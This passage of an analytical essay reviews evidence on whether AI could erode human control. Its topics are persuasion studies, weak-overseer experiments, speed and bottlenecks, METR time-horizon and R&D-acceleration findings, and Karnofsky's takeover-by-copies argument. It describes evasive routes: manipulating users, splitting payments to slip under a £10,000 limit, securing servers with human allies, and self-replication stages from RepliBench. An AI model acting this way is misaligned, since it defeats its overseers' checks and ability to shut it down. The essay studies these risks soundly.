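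The public did worse still in an experiment reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. Some of this loss occurred because users left out details that the chatbot needed. Better design might recover part of it, but that wouldn't make people useful as a check on the chatbot.

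If these results hold up in practice, a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to take the doctor out of the decision. There would still be good reasons to keep the doctor involved, such as examining the patient, obtaining consent and answering for mistakes, but a hospital under pressure to cut costs may find cheaper ways to do these things.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still expect the handover to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products and the spread of those products through society. They think products spread only as fast as human institutions can adapt, especially where mistakes can kill. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electricity because they first had to redesign the whole factory around electric motors. A hospital likewise has to rewrite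 its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its insurers and regulators before a program can diagnose patients on its own.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered that people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institution. A doctor can describe a case to a new chatbot on her phone the day it comes out. Both accounts can be true, because institutions may take twenty years to give AI systems the authority to decide, while the people who hold that authority may come to rely on AI advice within two. An official count of decisions made by AI would then miss most of the change.

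### Decisions nobody gave away

Grace's third step is the only one in which AI systems take something. AI Impacts quotes Richard Ngo, among others, in support. He describes AI assistants that manipulate their users emotionally, feed them biased information and receive more and more responsibility, until they are effectively in control of large organisations. AI could influence decisions that belong to other people by persuading them, and experimenters can test how persuasive it is.

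*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement before and after. A conversation changed people's opinions considerably more than a written message from the same model did. The version optimized most heavily for persuasion shifted opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 among people who had initially disagreed. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the models that did this best also made more false claims.

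Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, ran experiments before real elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. These results did not require unusual psychological tricks. But participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and outside an experiment most people would close the chat.

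People's opinions are also easier to change than decisions in which they have something to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came close to testing this. People took a quiz that paid for right answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. Quiz takers followed the model's advice about 7.6 percentage points more often than the human's, and the model was more persuasive for both right and wrong answers.

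This counts against the prediction without refuting it. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, and a few dollars on a quiz question is a small sacrifice. But all these models are well behind current ones. The evidence supports a modest version of Grace's third step, in which AI systems can influence many decisions that formally belong to people, but it does not show that a system could persuade a finance director to sign over the company.

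Drexler suggests a design that would weaken this step. A developer can train an AI adviser on how well a plan would work if the client followed it, without rewarding the adviser for getting the client to follow it. This training gives the adviser no reason to learn manipulation. Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons. A company that sells subscriptions has a motive to reward whatever keeps its customers subscribed.

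### From better software to lost control

The main objection to the whole chain is that people already own software that outperforms them at particular tasks, and they have not lost power as a result. Spam filters, route planners and trading programs make an enormous number of decisions every day, and their owners can generally do more because of them.

Who makes the most decisions is a poor guide to who has control. A shipping company might leave 99% of its decisions to software, including every route and every price, while its directors decide what the company is for and whether to keep the software. The directors would still be in control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, as long as the goals they set were reliably achieved. Grace's fourth step is therefore false as it stands. It is harder to reject the narrower claim that humans lose control if AI systems also decide what to aim for and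 whether the results are good enough.

People who use existing software usually still set the goal and can check the result. A driver with satellite navigation picks the destination and finds out within the hour if the route was wrong. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund ask an AI system to pick shares within limits they have set. It does well, so they let it propose the limits. Later they ask it to design the yearly report by which they judge its performance. Each request is sensible, but after the last one they have no independent grounds for dismissing the system. The objection that people already use superior software without losing control therefore covers the first request but not the third.

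Drexler's larger proposal is a way to stop at the first request. He expects a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than the single mind with its own goals that writers on superintelligence usually imagine. Together, the services could do anything such a mind could do. One service would propose designs for a bridge, another would look for faults in them, a third would estimate the costs, and engineers would choose. Developing new services would itself be a service. None of the services needs a plan for the world, and he argues that once people have them, a general agent with open-ended goals would offer no compelling extra value. He adds that systems with different training and tasks would find it hard to collude, because collusion is fragile and people can disrupt it.

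Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had argued against this kind of view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that acts for itself saves its owner the time of making each choice, and it can learn more by choosing which information to gather, so customers will pay more for agents than for tools. The market has largely developed as Branwen predicted, and companies now compete to sell agents that work for hours without supervision. Drexler treats agents as one kind of service, which works well for an agent that fixes a bug and then stops, but badly for one told to "run the online shop and make it grow". He shows that superhuman ability does not have to come with a loss of control, but his model is partly a recommendation, which people may not follow. He accepts that services would reduce the problem of controlling general agents without solving it, and that they could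 make dangerous agents easier to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that safety work should concentrate on keeping capability from turning into power. Much of this would be ordinary engineering. An AI system would get only the permissions its task requires, a circuit breaker would halt it if it behaved oddly, and auditors would examine its record. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of such supervision, just as much factory work became minding machines. Companies would have a commercial reason to pay for this supervision, because a system that nobody can control makes expensive mistakes.

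Their critics mostly accept the distinction but doubt that it will hold under competitive pressure. A firm that gives its agents wide permissions can move faster than one that doesn't, and it bears only the losses that its mistakes cause the firm itself. The two camps disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several people from the AI Futures Project agreed that AI with fully general human-level abilities would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. On that reading, *AI as Normal Technology* is mainly a forecast that such systems are a long way off, and its advice on control was written for weaker ones.

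The handover could also happen without any firm acting recklessly. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* discusses a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, who observe that most scenarios show AI systems suddenly outmanoeuvring people. They describe a slower alternative in which institutions gradually depend less on human participation, which affects wages and how much governments need their citizens. Permissions and circuit breakers are a poor defence against this, because at every stage the people in charge want the AI system to have the job.

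### What a check is worth when the checker is weaker

All of these replies to Grace rely on people checking AI systems that are better than they are. This may still work, because checking is often much easier than doing. A child who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm a finished one in a few minutes, and a simple program can check a formal mathematical proof however brilliant its author. When a decision can be checked this easily, it hardly matters that the checker is less capable than the AI.

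A weak judge can sometimes decide better after hearing strong advocates argue opposing sides. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who had not read it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. Without some evidence of that kind, the judge could only have gone by how well each model argued.

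A large capability gap erodes this advantage. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker language model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. They expressed the gap in Elo points, which are used to rank chess players. A player 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in eleven. At that gap, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game but only 10% of the time when it had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in computer code. No humans took part, so the percentages do not apply directly to human oversight, but the difference between the games suggests that the overseer's task matters about as much as its ability.

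Even a poor detection rate can discourage bad behaviour if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a system gains G from a harmful decision that goes unnoticed, loses L if it is caught, and is caught with probability p. The system benefits on average only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so with a 10% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain to deter it. A bank can meet this condition because a clerk who steals a hundred pounds risks losing a career. Deterrence fails if the penalty doesn't influence the system's decisions, or if a single success would end the checking for good, since the gain is then larger than any penalty people could impose.

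People could hand the checking to other AI systems, as Cotra's optimists hope. In Epoch's November test, however, the models rated their own output above better work by humans, so a company that let them mark their own reports would have received mediocre reports with good marks. A checker from a different developer might not share this bias, though models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes.

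The human checker can also get worse with time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, relying on a better adviser makes people less able to notice when the adviser is wrong, and the gap widens because people lose skill while the AI improves. A hospital can counter this by having its doctors do some examinations unaided, though they would miss a few growths that the AI would have caught.

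### Whether the future would then be bad

The last step in Grace's argument is that a future outside human control will be bad by human values. Grace has also raised doubts about this step. AI systems learn from vast amounts of human material and might pick up human values quite accurately, just as image generators learned to draw faces without anyone telling them that a face has a nose. Small errors in the values they learn might do only small damage. Large corporations also already pursue their own goals with abilities no individual has, and people have mostly lived with them.

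The corporate comparison is weaker than it looks, because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or stop working. The point about learned values is better, because it shows how the future could be good without human control, much as an airline passenger can get to Lisbon without flying the plane. But the outcome would then depend entirely on the AI systems' values, at a stage when people could no longer correct mistakes by retraining, as they can with an image generator that draws faces without noses.

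## Speed

People can correct an AI system only if they act before its decisions take effect. A supervisor who judged every decision perfectly, but always a week late, would control none of them. Speed could therefore give an AI system an advantage over people even if its judgment were no better than theirs.

### Four meanings of speed

Reaction time is the delay between a signal and a response. A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, while a trading program can respond to a price within millionths of a second. Machines have had this advantage for decades, and people rarely worry about it. Drivers accept, for example, that an airbag inflates before they know there has been a crash.

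Serial thinking speed is how quickly one mind gets through steps that have to follow one another. Total output is the amount of work that everyone finishes together. Adding people raises total output on work that can be divided, such as copying letters, but it does not speed up a long proof in proportion, because each line depends on the one before. Developers can raise total output by running many copies of a model in parallel, even if no copy thinks any faster.

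AI's rate of improvement is separate from its running speed. A company's models could run at the same speed for years while each new one was far more capable than the last. The rate of improvement determines how long people have to write laws, train inspectors and find out what a model does before a better one replaces it.

### Bostrom's fast mind and Aguirre's slow chief executive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. He imagines a human mind copied into software and running 10,000 times faster than a brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To this mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor. Bostrom distinguishes this from a mind that has better thoughts than people do. A human could understand any single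 thought of a purely fast mind but wouldn't have time to follow them all.

Aguirre's chief executive is in this position. She experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her company, which is also growing quickly.

| Time for the chief executive | Time for the company |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes on one decision | 8 hours 20 minutes, a full working day |
| An eight-hour night | 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks |
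| 40 hours at her desk | 2,000 hours, about one employee's working year |
| A two-week holiday | Nearly two years by the calendar |

Suppose her staff work around the clock in shifts and send her one question per hour of company time. She needs ten minutes to answer each, so she can answer 48 in an eight-hour day. Every 24 hours, 1,200 hours of company time pass, so she receives 1,200 questions and answers 4% of them.

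Honest staff would soon start to bypass her. A supplier's one-week offer of a good price expires while she is at lunch. After this happens a few times, the head of purchasing asks for permission to approve anything under £50,000, and she sensibly agrees. Somebody then has to choose which of the remaining questions she sees. Since she cannot read ten weeks of documents each morning, the people who did the work write her a one-page summary. Proposals start to arrive with the words "unless you object by tomorrow", even though a company day lasts only 29 minutes for her.

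She occasionally objects. Her staff tell her that three hundred people have been building on the decision for months and that reversing it would cost the company more than keeping it. She accepts this because it is true. Nobody has lied to her or disobeyed an order, and she can still dismiss anyone she likes. But she no longer decides what the company does, even though she formally meets several of Aguirre's five requirements for control, such as being able to override a decision.

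Company boards can stop mergers and sack chief executives despite spending far less time on the company than its employees do. A board that meets for one full day each quarter spends about 32 hours a year on the company, while each employee works about 2,000. But boards are a poor guide to overseeing fast AI, because directors can think as fast as managers. In a crisis they can catch up by meeting every day for a week, and they can pay auditors who also work at the managers' speed. Aguirre's chief executive could not catch up even if she never slept. She would need auditors as fast as her staff, and humans overseeing fast AI would need other AI systems to do that job.

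Unlike her, people can suspend an AI agent at six in the evening and restart it from the same point the next morning, or run it more slowly on less hardware. They set the ratio of fifty to one themselves, at least while they control the computers. But a company that pauses its agents every night loses two-thirds of their working time, and its competitors may not do the same.

### The slow part of the job

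Fast thinking speeds up only the part of a task that consists of thinking. If AI speeds up a share p of a task s times, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole task speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the underlying argument about computers with several processors. A project might need 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for a laboratory. If thinking becomes 50 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 1.8, and the project takes 11.8 days instead of 100, making it about 8.5 times faster. In the formula, p is 0.9, the share of the original time spent thinking, and s is 50. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the project would still take 10 days, so it could be at most 10 times faster.

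Many slow steps are physical. Cells take time to divide, and a cancer trial that measures five-year survival lasts at least five years. Builders usually allow concrete about four weeks to reach its design strength, and factories and robots take longer to build. Other steps are slow because people must take part. A court gives the other side time to reply, a patient needs to understand an operation before agreeing to it, and an election campaign lasts weeks.

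The formula assumes that the slow and fast parts stay in fixed proportions, but people can often rearrange the work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tested this assumption with a figure from the AI company Anthropic, whose contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Then even infinitely fast coding could at most have doubled code output, since 1/(1 − 0.5) is 2. The eightfold rise is more than these assumptions allow.

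Kwa then used a more flexible model, common in economics, in which a researcher's output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time spent coding. With eight times as much code and half of the time spent coding, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at roughly 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The figure could be lower still if AI writes wordier programs or if researchers now produce code of little value, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In his estimate, research per person rises much less than code because the slow part of the job still limits it.

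### When slowness protects people

In the 100-day project, waiting for the laboratory takes up 10% of the time before AI and 85% afterwards. Halving the wait would have shortened the original project by 5%, but would now shorten it by 42%. Skipping the laboratory would raise the speedup from 8.5 times to about 56 times, since only 1.8 of the original 100 days would remain. The faster AI becomes, the more a company loses by keeping any slow step, including the steps that let people check the AI's work.

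Slow steps protect people when nobody can skip them, or when the person who could waive them gains nothing from going faster. A drug company cannot measure five-year survival in two years, however good its software is. A judge does not lose customers by taking the time to hear both sides. The protection is weaker when the company doing the work also decides whether to wait. A software company can stop having people review its code at any time, and it benefits from doing so if the programs keep working. Some slow steps that look fixed may also have substitutes. A company might replace an experiment with a simulation, take a dispute to private arbitration, or build in a country that grants permits faster.

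Delay can also help the faster party. A month's notice gives a person a month to prepare, but it gives a mind running fifty times faster the equivalent of more than four years to think. In a lawsuit with equal deadlines, the faster side could draft and test many arguments for each one a human lawyer drafts. Delay is most useful to people when they can see what is happening and stop it, as with the construction of a large building. It does little against fraud, hacking or persuasion, which require no visible construction and are done without asking the victim's consent.

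### The flash crash and rules fixed in advance

Slow institutions already govern machines that act much faster than any official can. In share trading, people agree on rules at their own pace and build them into the exchange's computers, which apply them in a fraction of a second without an inspector approving each trade. If this works for share trading, it might work for fast AI systems too.

Events in US markets tested such rules on 6 May 2010. The two main market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described what happened in a joint report that September. At 2.32 p.m. an investment company started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the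 volume of trading, so the program sold faster.

In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At its lowest, the Dow Jones share index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Shares in some large companies sold for a penny.

At 2.45 p.m. and 28 seconds, a rule built into the Chicago exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds, which would have been too short for people to discuss what to do. During the pause, selling eased and buyers appeared, and the price soon began to recover. Individual shares continued to fall for some minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

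From June 2010, after the crash, exchanges halted trading for five minutes in any of the largest shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began to replace this rule with a system that blocks trades outside a moving band of prices. The crash took about half an hour, but the official explanation took nearly five months and the lasting rule took about three years.

The new rules caused their own problems on 24 August 2015, when they halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. So many halts at once made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth. The rules were suited to otherwise normal days when a few shares traded erratically.

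Rules fixed in advance can therefore control machines that nobody could supervise in real time, but share trading is a favourable case. A price is a number that a computer can check, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Most trading firms also wanted the market to survive. The permissions and circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would apply the same method to AI agents, for example by limiting how much they can spend. But it is much harder to write a rule that halts an agent when it has gained too much influence over the finance department. A misaligned system could also learn the limits and work around them. If an agent may not make payments above £10,000, it can make forty payments of £9,900 unless the rules also limit the total.

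Regulators improved the trading rules after learning from the crash what needed to change. People could improve AI rules in the same way, as long as they survived each failure and kept the power to change the rules.

### How fast AI systems work now

A large commercial model commonly writes around 100 tokens a second, or about 4,500 words a minute, since a token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. An adult reads about 240 words a minute and types perhaps 50. The model therefore writes about 90 times as fast as a person types, and a reviewer would need nearly 19 minutes to read all of what it writes in one minute.

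The lead is smaller for finished work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this partly to how fast they write code and partly to their needing fewer steps, because they look up less and often get a program right on the first try. On completed tasks, people are not yet in the position of Aguirre's chief executive, though they come closer to it if they insist on reading everything.

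The time horizon, METR's best-known measure, tracks how difficult a task an AI agent can complete, not how fast the agent works. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

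Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizons of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete measured in human working time, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That is more than three working days for a person, so a supervisor who waits for the finished result could be checking three days of human work that the agent did in one day.

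The length of the horizon is less certain than its growth rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

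The same proportional increase in task length can raise difficulty by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Task length can therefore double at a steady rate on METR's chart while the rate at which models are improving changes.

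Work that requires judgement is a more serious limit. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs the company's models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

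*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, but most jobs have neither. The comparison is a good reason not to treat 27 hours as the length of an ordinary job that AI can do alone, though it does not refute METR's results on checkable tasks.

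For now, this unevenness gives people some control. An agent that gets stuck after twenty minutes of messy work has to ask a person for help, which gives that person a chance to check on it. On clearly defined work, an agent may not ask for days, so people lose these chances first on this kind of work.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies use their models to help build better models, so the pace of improvement may be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers.

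METR publicly relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

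Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore check some of the evidence for the acceleration, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of how much of the acceleration AI caused.

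METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also reports a small experiment, one that does not depend on a company's internal data. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models rather than people with and without AI.

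A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it in three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods as well as through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
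2. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing. Cotra puts it at perhaps ten times today.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compares the result to a "time warp bubble" in which Anthropic's researchers experience ten days for each day outside, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times, but such reports are weak evidence. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Kwa's article also cites a simpler formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which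 a labour gain of only 3.5 times would double the pace of research.

Because of the bubble, anyone outside Anthropic is in the position of the slow chief executive, with a speed disadvantage of ten to one if Cotra is right. For legislators, though, the doubling in the overall rate of progress matters more. If a law takes two years to pass, AI will have advanced as much in that time as it used to in four. That gap is far smaller than fifty to one, but it would still make many laws out of date before they took effect.

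Whether the pace keeps rising depends largely on how rigid the bottlenecks are. If researchers work ten times faster and overall progress only doubles in speed, the strict bottleneck formula implies that about 56% of the process has sped up. Even infinitely fast researchers could then raise progress to only 2.25 times its original pace, so most of the acceleration would already have happened. Cotra's more flexible model has no such ceiling, because extra labour can always make up for some missing compute.

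*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the strict formula. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders most need to choose between the two models. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes the middle view that a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow things down later.

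People also remain part of the process. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause a system. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Human decisions like these are slow, and a company under competitive pressure gains by making them faster.

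Outside checks are slower still. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for when AI begins to speed up its research dramatically, and in early November the company told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" one of them. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold by that date. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. At twice the old pace, AI would have made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it used to make in seven months.

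## Copying and acting together

AI companies get much of their speed by running many copies of a model at once. A developer needs only the weights and some spare hardware to make another copy, which starts with everything the original learned in training. People can't be copied this way, so a hospital that wants another surgeon has to find someone who has already spent decades growing up and training.

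Operators can also copy an agent partway through a job, which a manager can't do with a human employee. If an agent has spent an hour reading a company's contracts, its operator can start fifty more agents from that point, all with access to everything the first one read.

Copies also share their faults. Fifty accountants checking the same books will make different mistakes, so one may notice what another missed, whereas fifty copies of a model that misreads a certain kind of invoice will probably all misread it. This makes the copies a worse audit team than fifty equally able people, but it helps anyone overseeing them, because a fault found in one copy probably exists in the rest.

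An operator starts most copies, pays for the hardware, usually knows how many copies there are and can switch them off. In self-replication, an AI system sets up a working copy of an AI model on another computer without human help, and that computer's owner may not know the copy is there. By Emerson's reasoning, an operator has leverage over copies that have nowhere else to run, so self-replication could weaken that leverage.

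### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Many accounts of AI takeover depend on superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky leaves it out of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog *Cold Takes*. He supposes that AI systems can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He also supposes that for some reason they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they would succeed. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

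1. A human-level model costs far more to train than to run, so the computing that trained it could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
2. The copies earn money, which buys more hardware, and do research that makes each copy cheaper to run. Their number could reach billions.
3. Some of them secure servers that people cannot easily shut down. They might recruit human allies to rent the servers, or make it look as if they were still working for the company that runs them.
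4. From there they gather allies and weapons until they can overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky compares this to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them even if none of them was a genius.

His arithmetic is correct. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which he rounds to 300 million. It could also run 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's roughly five billion people of working age, within his range of 5–10%.

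The inputs are much less certain. Karnofsky based them on a report by Cotra that estimated how much computing a transformative AI system would need. He assumed that running each copy would take about a tenth of the computing in that report's central estimate. Using the central estimate, with the computing for training unchanged, would cut the total to about 32 million copies. But he points out that the report's central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his figure.

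The argument depends even more on coordination than on numbers. Three hundred million copies working for thousands of rival firms under different instructions are not an army just because there are many of them. Karnofsky considers the objection that competing AI systems would keep one another in check. He answers that this would not help if the systems had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them, which is true but only restates his initial assumption.

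Karnofsky's third step is the first in which AI systems take anything. Until then, every copy runs on hardware that somebody owns and can turn off. He describes several ways AI systems could get around this and admits they are speculative. He adds that keeping advanced AI rare would also be dangerous, because the world's other computers would be idle or doing simpler work. A single system that broke into enough of them could copy itself many times with little competition for hardware.

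### How many copies the hardware could run

A rough estimate for today's models needs only the amount of text used in training, the length of training and the speed at which each copy writes. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. To process one token, hardware does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the hardware also calculates how to adjust each parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

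If training lasted T seconds, the hardware performed 6ND/T operations a second. A copy that writes r tokens a second needs 2Nr operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives the number of copies that the training hardware could run:

copies = (6ND/T) / (2Nr) = 3D/(rT)

The size of the model cancels out, since a larger model takes more computation to run but also needed more hardware to train in the same time. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, and each copy generates 50 tokens a second. The hardware could then run 45 trillion / (50 × 8.64 million) copies, or about 104,000.

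The estimate of 104,000 copies assumes that the developer uses all its training hardware to run copies, that the hardware runs as efficiently as in training, and that copies write but never read. None of these is realistic. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. At a third of their training efficiency, they could run about 35,000 copies. Agents also read a lot. If each read ten new tokens of files and web pages for every token it wrote, that alone would reduce the estimate from 104,000 to about 9,500. Both corrections together reduce it to about 3,200, and long documents lower it further because each copy needs memory to hold them.

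If each copy ran faster, the developer could run fewer of them. At 100 tokens a second, the original figure halves to 52,000 copies, but total output stays the same. The number of copies rises if the developer owns more hardware than it used for training, or finds a more efficient way to run the model. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on one famous mathematics problem, so the size of the estimate is at least plausible.

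Over 100 days, 104,000 copies would do a total of about 28,500 years of work. Karnofsky's total is about 11,000 times larger because he assumes that training a model takes far more computing relative to running it. Running hundreds of millions of copies would therefore require much more hardware than training one present-day model does, or copies that need much less computing to run.

Humans still far outnumber such a workforce of AI copies, but the outcome of a particular contest usually depends on how many are on each side. Even 3,200 copies would overwhelm a government ministry with forty cybersecurity staff. A company with 100,000 copies would have a workforce the size of a large multinational's, working around the clock, which would affect wages as well as human control over AI.

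### Copies that an AI system makes

All those copies would run on hardware that the developer controls. Whether an AI system would spread beyond that hardware depends on whether it could set up copies elsewhere and whether it would try.

RepliBench, a test from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting the model's weights, installing them on new hardware, and keeping access to that hardware. The success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tasks are simplified versions of what a system would have to do in the real world. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

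A system can also score well on each part of a task and still be unlikely to complete the whole. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and those chances were independent, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. In the real world, it would also have to remain undetected.

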